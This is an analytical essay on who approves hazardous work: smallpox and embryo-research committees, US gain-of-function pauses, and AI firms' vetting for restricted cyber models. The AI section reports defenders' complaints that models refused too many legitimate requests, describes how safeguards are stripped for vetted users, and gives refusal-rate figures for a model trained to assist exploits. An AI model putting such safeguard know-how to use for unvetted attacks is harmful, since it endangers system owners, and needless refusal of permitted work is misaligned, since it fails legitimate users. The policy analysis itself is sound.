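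### Smallpox and horsepox

Only two laboratories, the CDC in Atlanta and VECTOR near Novosibirsk, Russia, may hold live smallpox virus. WHO says it convened its variola committee in 1999 to oversee all research with the live virus, safety and security inspections of the two sites, and the distribution of the virus's DNA to other researchers.

A scientific subcommittee approves individual proposals. The proposals it approved for 2013 and 2014 were all extensions of existing projects, according to WHO's summary of the committee's 2014 meeting. The committee advises on wider questions. When it recommended letting other laboratories work with fragments of up to 20% of the smallpox virus's genome, WHO still had to agree, as Miller reported in *7 recommendations on smallpox*.

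The committee has also advised, by consensus, that the two laboratories should keep the virus for research. WHO's member states endorsed this at the 2024 World Health Assembly and plan to review it by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. The People's Health Movement, which wants the stocks destroyed, points out that in 2019 the committee itself saw no need to keep live virus for new vaccines beyond the studies it had already approved. The argument for keeping it now has to be based on other work, such as drugs and diagnostic tests.

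Few scientific materials are under such close international control, but the committee's remit covers much less than the full danger of smallpox returning. In 2017 it became public that David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta had built horsepox virus from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. A drug company hoping to develop a vaccine had paid for the work. Horsepox is not a serious threat to people, but it is related to smallpox, and the same general method could probably produce the smallpox virus.

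Evans had told the WHO committee that his team had synthesized horsepox. The committee had no power to stop the work, because horsepox is not variola, the virus that causes smallpox, and Alberta is not one of the two repositories authorized to hold variola. The P3CO framework would not have applied either, since it covers research funded by the US Department of Health and Human Services and a company was paying for this work.

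The committee can arrange inspections of the two official smallpox stocks, but not of every laboratory able to assemble a virus. Its oversight of those stocks also did not reveal the old smallpox vials found in an American storeroom in 2014. In 2021 the committee discussed how one country had reconstructed the COVID-19 virus from its published genetic sequence before reporting its first case, according to WHO. The committee saw this as a benefit because it sped up the response to the pandemic, but the same ability makes control of physical samples a weaker safeguard.

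### The British embryo licence

The HFEA can refuse permission. Its committee cannot waive some limits: donors must consent, nobody may transfer a research embryo to a woman, and no embryo may develop in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Applicants also need approval from an independent research ethics committee before they apply, according to the HFEA's *Applying for a research licence*.

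The Licence Committee then applies two tests set out in HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026). It must be satisfied that the research needs to use embryos. It must also consider whether the work is "necessary or desirable" for a purpose listed in law, or for knowledge that could help with serious disease. The first test is stricter. A project with an excellent medical purpose should fail it if the scientists could learn the same thing without embryos.

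At least three committee members must be present, nobody may abstain, and a simple majority decides. A tied vote defeats a proposal to grant, suspend or revoke a licence. A panel of three HFEA staff can handle simple renewals.

The committee must give written reasons for its decision. If it is inclined to refuse, it must tell the applicant, who has 28 days to respond. Different members then hear the response. If they also refuse, the applicant can go to an appeals committee, which considers the application from scratch and cannot include HFEA members, HFEA staff or licence holders.

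Only the applicant or licence holder can bring these appeals. Someone who thinks the committee wrongly approved a project has no equivalent right to a new hearing. That may be fair where a refusal mainly harms the scientist. But where the research involves a dangerous virus, it would give a bad project several chances to win approval and its opponents only one chance to stop it.

### What a vote can and cannot fix

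A committee can guard against bad projects by requiring more of its members to agree, but it then blocks more good ones. Suppose that five reviewers judge independently and each is wrong 20% of the time. A majority approves a bad project if at least three of them err:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 5.8%.

Suppose a committee has five members who each err independently 20% of the time. If all five must approve a project, the chance that a bad one gets through is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. But there is also a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one member wrongly objects to a good project and blocks it.

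Whether a committee should require unanimity depends on how much harm a bad project could do. If ten of every hundred proposals are bad, a majority rule would on average approve 0.6 bad ones and block five good ones. Unanimity would approve almost no bad ones but block about 60 good ones. Compared with majority rule, it would block nearly a hundred more good projects for each additional bad one it stopped. That could be sensible if the bad project might start a pandemic, but it wouldn't be for most embryo research.

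In practice the reviewers read the same file, so they share some errors. Suppose that half of each reviewer's 20% error comes from something that misleads all five at once, such as an applicant's risk assessment that omits a danger. The results change a good deal:

| Votes needed | Bad project approved, independent errors | Good project blocked, independent errors | Bad project approved, half the error shared | Good project blocked, half the error shared |
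|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 11% | 11% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% | 10% | 19% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 67% | 10% | 50% |

Requiring a unanimous vote is now barely better than requiring a majority at stopping bad projects, and it still blocks half the good ones. The extra votes add little protection because one document can mislead all five members.

Assuming that reviewers are independent can make a committee's vote look far more reliable than it is. The NSABB split 12 to 6 on Fouchier's paper. If its 18 voters had been independent and each right 80% of the time, that split on a question that had seemed evenly balanced would put the odds that the majority was right at about 4,000 to 1. Nobody should have been that confident in the decision, because all 18 had read the same manuscripts and heard the same briefings, and the board had recommended the opposite a few months earlier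 on less information.

Shared interests push reviewers' errors in one direction. If five colleagues all want their university to keep a grant, each might approve a bad project 40% of the time instead of 20%. Even if they judged it independently, a majority would then approve it 32% of the time. If each reviewer's error rate rose above 50%, adding more reviewers of the same kind would make a bad approval more likely. Two outsiders on a five-person biosafety committee can ask awkward questions, but the other three members can still outvote them.

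The HFEA deals with part of this problem. Members with a conflict of interest may not consider the matter, and no member may discuss the papers with anyone before the meeting, so each forms an opinion separately. The HFEA's own inspector also gives the committee a recommendation, so it does not have to rely on the applicant's account. But every member reads the same recommendation, and a mistake in it could mislead them all.

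## What happened when hazardous research was paused with exceptions?

At least four times since 1974, scientists or the US government have paused a whole class of biological experiments while they worked out rules for it. Scientists imposed the first two pauses on themselves, and nobody had the job of granting exceptions. The government imposed the other two by withholding funding, so officials had to decide which projects to allow.

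### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published an open letter about recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would put DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses into bacteria. Other work could continue, though the letter urged care with some of it. The request had no legal force, but scientists apparently observed it.

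The letter also asked for an international meeting early the next year, which gave the pause a natural end. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their containment to the estimated risk, but that a few experiments were still too dangerous. NIH, which had already set up an advisory committee on recombinant DNA as the letter had asked, issued guidelines in June 1976. It relaxed them over the following years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

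The guidelines have lasted half a century, with many revisions. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) opened a consultation on replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and remove unnecessary requirements for low-risk research.

### The flu researchers' moratorium, 2012–13

In January 2012, during the dispute over publishing the two H5N1 papers, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop some of their work for 60 days. They would do no research leading to H5N1 viruses that spread more easily between mammals, and no experiments with live viruses already shown to spread between ferrets (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

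The moratorium was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year. Late in 2012 three of the leading researchers called for a restart, saying that some countries had met the conditions for it and others nearly had. In January 2013 the original signatories, with one more, declared the moratorium over, so the people whose experiments were on hold decided for themselves when it was safe to resume.

They did have some grounds. In December 2012 NIH had shown flu researchers a draft of new funding rules for H5N1 work, and the final version came out in February 2013, a month after the moratorium ended. Under these rules HHS could fund an experiment only if, among other things, the new virus could also arise in nature and no safer method would answer the question. But the rules covered only H5N1. When another bird flu, H7N9, began killing people in China that spring, HHS had to extend the rules to cover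 it in August.

### The funding pause of 2014–17

In 2014, US government laboratories mishandled live anthrax, found forgotten smallpox and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. None of these incidents involved making a virus more dangerous, as Epstein points out, but they made officials less confident that even the best laboratories could contain such a virus.

On 17 October 2014, the U.S. government paused new funding for certain experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. The pause covered work that officials could reasonably expect to make these viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. Researchers could still test natural viruses, unless the tests were likely to have the same effect. The government also asked everyone else doing such work to stop voluntarily, whoever funded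 it.

Whether researchers with projects already under way were ordered or only asked to pause depended on how the government funded them. Work under government contracts had to stop, but the pause was voluntary for work under existing grants, as the U.S. government (2014) explained in an FAQ that November.

To exempt a project, the head of the funding agency had to determine in writing that it was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Epstein stresses the word "urgently", because necessary research that could wait for the new policy did not qualify. A researcher applied to the official who managed the grant or contract. Agency staff decided whether the pause covered the experiment and, if so, whether it might qualify for an exemption, and then referred it to the head of the agency. The published procedure included a promise of speed but no deadline, outside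 reviewer or appeal.

NIH initially wrote to the leaders of 18 projects. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reported that, when the pause ended, NIH director Francis Collins told reporters the final count was 21 projects, ten of which had received exemptions. CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014* (2014) reported that by 18 December 2014 NIH had exempted five MERS studies and two flu studies and had refused no request. These first seven exemptions took two months.

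The ten exemptions were split evenly between flu and MERS, according to *A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted*, a New York Times report. Science Trends' *U.S. Has Lifted A 3-Year Long Ban On Creating Deadly Viruses* gives the subjects of the projects that stayed on hold. If all these counts refer to the same projects, they fit together like this:

| Projects | Flu | MERS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
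| Stopped by the pause | 13 | 8 | 21 |
| Exempted within two months | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Exempted later | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Still on hold when the pause ended | 8 | 3 | 11 |

So nearly half the projects passed a test meant for urgent cases. Either NIH applied the test generously or the pause had covered too much research, and the MERS projects suggest the second. MERS was spreading at the time, and scientists had no rodent in which to test drugs against it. Kanta Subbarao, a government virologist, had solved the same problem for SARS by developing a form of the virus that made mice sicker. The pause covered any virus made more harmful to mammals, including mice, so it stopped her from trying this with MERS. MERS researchers defended their work at a National Academies meeting in December and won over some sceptics, and NIH granted the exemptions within days.

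### Surveillance and vaccines

Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, said NIH had ordered her to stop projects that included tracking circulating flu viruses, according to KPBS's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014). The October announcement had allowed for work on natural viruses, so the order seems to have been broader than the policy. In November, the government confirmed that surveillance should continue unless it involved altering viruses to make them more dangerous. It also said the pause did not affect computer modelling, or work with single genes that produced no infectious virus.

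Even Kawaoka, a scientist at the centre of the debate, said he needed NIH's guidance on whether the pause covered some of his projects. He also warned that repeated pauses would slow improvements in vaccines and antiviral drugs. Science Trends reported that the halted projects included work on better seasonal flu vaccines, but the evidence that the pause hindered vaccine work is weaker than the evidence that it hindered surveillance. Some vaccine researchers evidently thought their work was close to what the pause covered, since Ping (2015), *Development of high-yield influenza A virus vaccine viruses*, states that all the experiments had finished before 17 October 2014.

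The rules that replaced the pause dealt with both complaints. In 2016 the NSABB proposed that surveillance and vaccine production would not need special review unless a project created a sufficiently dangerous virus. The White House guidance of January 2017 exempted both kinds of work entirely. Tom Inglesby, who directed a health security centre at Johns Hopkins, called the exemption for surveillance a potentially serious weakness, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*.

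### Funders judging their own grants

In May 2016 NIAID, the NIH institute for infectious diseases, told EcoHealth Alliance, a New York research group, that one of its grants might fall under the pause (NIAID, 2016). The work included building hybrids of bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China and testing them in mice that carried a human protein. U.S. Right to Know, a group critical of such research, reports in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* that an internal NIH committee considered whether the pause covered the experiments.

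NIH decided that it did not. But it added a condition to the grant that the researchers had to stop the work and tell NIH if any hybrid grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original virus. The condition suggests that NIH was not certain how the hybrids would behave. Epstein thinks the decision was within NIH's rights, because the definition required a subjective judgement. NIH has since said that the viruses in this project were too genetically different to have given rise to the one that causes COVID-19, whose origin remains unresolved.

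NIH had chosen the project, was paying for it, and then ruled that its own pause did not apply. Even if the ruling was correct, outsiders had no good way to tell it from a lenient one. In 2021 Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, the director of NIH's infectious disease institute, shouted at each other in a Senate hearing over whether NIH had funded "gain-of-function" research in Wuhan. Paul used the term for any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it only for work that required special review.

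Under the later rules, it was again unclear which projects officials should have caught. In a survey of American biosafety professionals that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, but HHS has reviewed only four projects. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same institutions or misunderstood the definition, but funders may also have failed to send most of this research for review.

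### The May 2025 order

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an order on "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a pathogen more dangerous by giving it new or stronger properties. A 2024 policy on much of the same research was due to take effect the next day. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

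In June, NIH ended its support for risky gain-of-function research by foreign entities in "countries of concern" or in countries without adequate oversight, and suspended its support for the rest. Grantees had 13 days to report any affected work, including unfunded collaborations, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

This time the agency's leaders overruled its scientists. Staff at NIAID listed the projects that might count as dangerous, then removed those they thought did not. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. This account comes from a leadership statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. Pausing everything on the list avoids the risk that staff will exempt a project they favour,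 but it also stops work that the people who know it best consider harmless.

The 120-day deadline passed in early September 2025. Two weeks later, Reason (2025) reported that no policy had appeared and that there were signs NIH was still funding risky virus research. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out on 28 July 2026, nearly eleven months late.

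The policy bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen spread more easily, changing which species it infects and recreating an extinct pathogen. Unlike the 2014 pause, the policy does not depend on a list of named viruses. Research that only might produce such an outcome can receive funding after a new independent body reviews it, normally within 90 days. Agency heads can request a 30-day review, but not an exemption from the ban, in a declared public health or agricultural emergency or for work critical to national security, and only if the potential benefits exceed the risks.

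The review body must report on its recommendations every year, and its members must have no conflicts of interest. Researchers still make the first judgement, in writing, about whether their own proposals are covered, but the body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is not covered. These rules improve on 2014, when the funding agency alone made the decision. However, the agencies set up the new body, and it only makes recommendations to them.

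The 2025 suspension was still in force in early October 2026. It continues until agencies have issued their own guidance and the review body exists. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that the projects NIH has identified stay paused until then. The review body was due by mid-October and the guidance by mid-November.

Critics of risky virology welcomed the policy, including Wain-Hobson in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. In August two scientists, Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff, argued in the Baltimore Sun that the country needs gain-of-function research to fight future pandemics. Wain-Hobson replied in *Headwinds and harm* that they had confused gain-of-function research with the dangerous kind. Five years after the Senate hearing, people were still arguing over what the term meant. RAND's *A Standardized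 Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria for what counts as dangerous.

### Research without federal money

The voluntary moratoriums could cover a laboratory in any country, such as Fouchier's in the Netherlands, whoever funded it, but only if its scientists agreed. The two government pauses bound scientists who wanted American public money, and the government could only ask others to join. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch wanted the 2014 pause extended to privately funded experiments, but Epstein explains that the executive branch cannot do this without authority from Congress.

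The 2026 policy goes as far as it can without a new law. Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must report each year any dangerous or potentially dangerous research they do with non-federal money. The government "strongly" encourages institutions with no federal money to set up equivalent oversight, and warns that failing to do so may count against them if they later apply for federal funding. The warning has little force for a company that never intends to apply, such as one that pays for its own vaccine research.

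### From a pause to permanent rules

All but the first of these pauses lasted much longer than planned.

| Pause | Planned length | Actual length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Until a meeting early in 1975 | About 7 months | NIH guidelines, June 1976 |
| H5N1 flu | 60 days | About a year | H5N1 funding rules, a month later |
| Influenza, SARS and MERS funding | Less than a year | 3 years and 2 months | HHS review before funding |
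| Dangerous gain-of-function research | 120 days to write a policy | 17 months so far | The 2026 policy, not yet in full operation |

Paul Duprex, a virologist at Boston University who opposed the 2014 pause, took some comfort at the start that the process was "not open-ended". The government had allowed nine months, six for advice and three for writing the policy. But the pause would end only when a new policy was in place. The risk-benefit study arrived in April 2016, the NSABB's advice in May 2016 and the White House guidance in January 2017. HHS released its own framework in December 2017, and NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted the pause the same day. The delays hurt the scientists whose work had stopped, not the officials writing the rules. No other department issued an equivalent policy, so the pause remained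 in effect for the rest of the government.

Collins said that the new framework only regularised the case-by-case approvals NIH had already been making. Only two of the 11 projects still on hold went through the new review. The other nine may have ended, changed or fallen outside the new definition. Inglesby would have preferred to see the framework working before the pause ended, and HHS could have tested it on those two projects.

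## How do AI companies choose who may use their restricted models?

In early 2026 two AI companies began selecting users for cybersecurity capabilities that they would not give the public. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February, and Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April. Each company has a stake in whom it admits, because those users are usually also its customers. NIH also had a stake when it ruled on its own grants during the 2014 pause.

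A restricted model can be a public model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5.2 only to vetted users, but both are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable has extra safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas. So when Anthropic reviews an applicant, it is mostly deciding which safeguards to remove.

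### From a partner list to an application form

Anthropic launched Glasswing with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the large security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. It offered them and other early participants up to $100 million in free use of the model. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, it explained that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet its security requirements. The Financial Times reported that the new partners included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

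Anthropic first chose users by the importance of the software they looked after. This puts the model where a software flaw would do the most damage, but it leaves out good researchers who don't work for large organisations.

On 6 October Anthropic broadened access through an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. Glasswing members move to the highest tier. OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. The terms below are as of late 2026 and come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's overview of Daybreak. Some of the work is penetration testing, or attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.

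| Tier | Who may apply | Work it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
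| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Finding and fixing flaws, analysing malicious software |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses and other organisations | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits |

All three of Anthropic's tiers include Mythos models, and each higher tier has fewer safeguards. An independent researcher with a paid account can therefore apply to use a successor to the model that about 50 organisations had access to in April. Anthropic limited access to that short list for about six months.

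### What an applicant has to prove

To get Defense Access, an individual must show Anthropic a government photo ID, describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also supply its legal name, address and registration number, and attest to basic protections, such as requiring a second proof of identity when staff sign in. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, which is enough time to establish who someone is but probably not to learn much about their judgement. By comparison, the Federal Select Agent Program can take years to approve a new laboratory.

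Red Team Access requires evidence of competence. A company's own testing team must name its leader, prove that the company has an established security programme, and show certificates, published work or a redacted test report. A specialist firm needs only one recognised credential, such as a testing accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A firm without one can still apply if it has two certified testers, a recent client reference and at least a year of registration. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, though heavy demand has caused delays.

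Organisations at this level must also attest that they carry out background checks. Employers therefore judge their own staff, as they do for Tier 1 pathogens, and the Army's failure with Bruce Ivins shows how much an employer can miss in such checks.

Specialized Access is for a few teams that can show why the tier below is not enough. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government and sets no deadline.

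The programme's October terms, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), list reasons for turning down an applicant. Anthropic may be unable to confirm what an organisation does, or may think its main business isn't cyber defence. It also considers whether someone could divert the capability, or whether a government could compel the organisation to hand over access. It is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. An honest firm could fail on the last two grounds because they concern its circumstances more than its conduct.

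### Why OpenAI has two tiers

Security workers had complained that AI models refused too many legitimate requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). But a defender checking whether a flaw is real may ask for the same exploit as a criminal would.

Separate screening software may block a request to one of OpenAI's models before the model answers, or the model may refuse because of its training. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Blue removed the screening for GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, but left the model's own refusals in place. Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

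OpenAI measured the difference with a set of requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or gaining an administrator's powers:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialist model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The test is OpenAI's own and covers only the riskiest kind of work, so Blue may still be useful to defenders. The results do show that vetting matters most for Red, because someone wrongly admitted there gets nearly all of the extra help with these attacks, while someone wrongly admitted to Blue gets almost none.

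OpenAI's checks follow the same order. In February it verified identities automatically, and it later added tiers for people willing to do more to prove who they were, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. An individual applying for Blue must now be at least 18, have a paid account, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Red requires separate approval and stronger verification. Even then, an organisation needs further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialist model.

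OpenAI also considers the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible, but it favours applicants who are already well connected. A large contract does not guarantee admission.

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict what users can do for other people. OpenAI bans reselling Daybreak or building it into a product for customers. Anthropic requires separate approval for each outside service, and in the simplest case the firm's own staff must operate the model and give the customer only finished work. These rules stop a licensed firm from licensing others, but let it help firms that don't qualify. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a partner scheme for security firms that use the company's restricted models on clients' behalf.

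Access to the riskier biological capabilities is narrower. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety, security and governance before giving them access. It acknowledges that its ordinary safeguards hinder some beneficial research. Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* mentions a biology access programme that it developed with the US government.

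### Records and withdrawal

Since the models stay on the companies' machines or those of their cloud providers, the companies can monitor how people use them. Anthropic stores Mythos users' requests and the model's answers for 30 days by default, though some organisations are exempt. Automated systems flag suspicious use, and the verification programme normally requires that people be able to review the flags. Anthropic is preparing a system to run automated checks on records kept in the customer's own storage, so that a hospital or bank would not have to hand them over.

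OpenAI monitors Daybreak too, and approved users are not automatically exempt from data retention. Users of GPT-6 Cyber must connect from approved internet addresses, which makes a stolen password less useful.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can tell from a request alone whether the user has permission to attack a particular system. A hired tester and a criminal might both ask how to get past the same login page. Anthropic therefore requires in-house and government testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI makes users responsible for staying within their authorisation. Monitoring can reveal unusual activity, such as a hospital's security team probing a foreign bank, but someone testing one plausible target without permission would be much harder to notice.

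Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Serving customers without approval is also a ground for removal. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces automatically lose the special access until it is back within the limit. OpenAI told existing individual users to adopt the new security keys by 1 October 2026 or lose access. Its overview of Daybreak explains in detail how to get access, but gives no procedure for suspending a user or contesting a suspension.

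The largest withdrawal of access so far came when the US government, under export controls, ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the public version. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations with the government's approval. The order was unrelated to users' conduct, so even defenders who had followed every rule lost access. Anyone who relies on a hosted model for daily security work faces the same risk.

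### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Restricted access has led to many reports of software flaws. Glasswing partners had found 10,000 serious ones by June, and Mythos flagged another 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. An estimated 6,202 of these were high-severity or critical, according to *Anthropic expands restricted Mythos access to roughly 150–200 organizations*, a summary by the aggregator Particle News. It adds that independent sampling confirmed more than 90% of the findings that people had reviewed.

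That high rate suggests that the model was not simply producing false alarms. But attackers can still exploit a confirmed flaw until somebody writes a fix and users install it. If nine in ten of the 6,202 were real, maintainers would have had more than 5,500 serious flaws to repair. Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them.

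When Glasswing launched, Anthropic reported that maintainers had fixed two flaws it had found using Mythos Preview. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The other was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

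The flaws reported in OpenAI's August announcement had not all been repaired either. Its researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws that an attacker could use together in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI says Google has fixed one of them (CVE-2026-15903). The researchers also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, three critical ones in a database and at least five in a mobile operating system. OpenAI was still working with others to disclose and repair these.

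The largest count of repairs comes from Claude Security, a product that ran on a public model, Claude Opus 4.8. CyberScoop reported that people used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. So the restricted models seem to be very good at finding flaws, but defenders may not need them for much of the remaining work. A better measure of Glasswing than the number of flaws discovered would be how many serious flaws its partners fixed before an attacker found them.

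### Two applicants for a biological tool

Biologists have different credentials from cybersecurity firms, which have certificates and public records of the flaws they have found. The developers of specialised biological tools are also often small groups without a vetting department. Carter and Butchello's framework for these developers sorts tools into four risk levels and requires more of users who want a riskier tool or their own copy.

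| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will bind to other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
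| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

Developers assign the level themselves, ideally with help from biosecurity experts. They should consider a higher level if the tool uses new experimental data, produces working designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that developers have no established method for choosing a level, so two developers could put similar tools at different levels.

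Suppose a virologist at a large university wants to download the level 4 tool to study how a dangerous virus might escape existing vaccines. She can supply everything the developer asks for within an afternoon. The developer first checks her university email address, then looks at her passport or calls her by video, finds her publications, and asks her to complete a training module if one exists. Because she wants the full model, it also asks for her grant documents and evidence that the university supports or oversees the project, and it may telephone a colleague who knows her plans.

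The other applicant is a four-month-old start-up in Nairobi with three employees that wants to use the same tool to design a vaccine. Its founders have no publications or grants. For a level 3 tool hosted by its developer, a working website and a reasonable explanation of who they are could be enough. For hosted use of the level 4 tool, they would also need to prove their identities and show that their company does relevant work. The framework lets applicants who lack the usual evidence explain their situation, so a careful reviewer could admit the start-up.

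The founders would probably not get the download. An investor's letter might document their funding, but the only colleague who could confirm the project is another founder, and the company may have nobody to oversee safety. Hosted access is a sensible compromise. The developer can watch for unusual requests, and the founders don't have to buy computers to run the model. Some hosted tools also let users adapt the model with their own data.

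Carter and Butchello recognise that tests of legitimacy tend to favour rich, established institutions, particularly over those in the Global South. One of their interviewees wanted a person rather than software to decide who gets access. However, impostors can exploit flexible criteria because they can also write a reasonable explanation.

The framework's checks may be too lenient on the virologist. They establish that she is a real scientist with a real project, but not that she is reliable, and Ivins would very probably have passed them. For their riskiest orders, companies that sell synthetic DNA often also ask for a biosafety officer's signature. Carter and Butchello ask for less because an AI tool supplies only information, and someone still has to make the organism. That is reasonable for a hosted tool but less reassuring for a downloaded one, because the developer would have trouble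 finding out if the virologist broke a ban on sharing the file.

### Access for outside evaluators

Unlike defenders, who want the model to do a job, evaluators test it for dangerous capabilities. They want to know the worst it could do, so they may need a version that doesn't refuse any requests. Companies also have a reason to give evaluators less access than defenders, because evaluators' findings could delay a release.

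Evaluators often get little time. Apollo, an independent testing group, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They propose three access levels that combine access to the model with information about it:

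| Level | What the evaluator can do | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send requests and read answers, with minimal information about the model | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2, "grey-box" | See some internal data, such as the probabilities behind each word, with substantial information | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3, "white-box" | Examine the model's internal workings and retrain it, with comprehensive information | A very large jump, or a release that depends on the result |

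An evaluator with only black-box access may not know whether a poor answer means the model lacks a skill, is refusing to use it or needs a better prompt. Reading the model's written reasoning can help distinguish these cases, and retraining the model can bring out abilities that ordinary requests miss. More time also helps, because evaluators can fix a faulty test and rerun it. They are then less likely to overlook or exaggerate a danger.

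Deeper access lets an evaluator do more harm. A dishonest evaluator could use a model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack, or learn how to defeat the safeguards on the public version. Even an honest one who works for several companies might accidentally pass trade secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, logs of every action, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them. Evaluators can also study some of a model's internal workings through a special API without getting a copy of the weights.

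These are good reasons to vet evaluators carefully, but they don't explain why the developer should choose them. An evaluator who depends on the company for the next invitation has a reason to go easy on it, a problem that doesn't arise when a company checks a customer's identity. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term, and the three levels are an attempt to make it more specific. Some evaluators are public bodies. SecurityBrief UK reported that OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, an earlier specialist model, to the British institute and its American counterpart for testing.

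### The complaint about "kingmakers"

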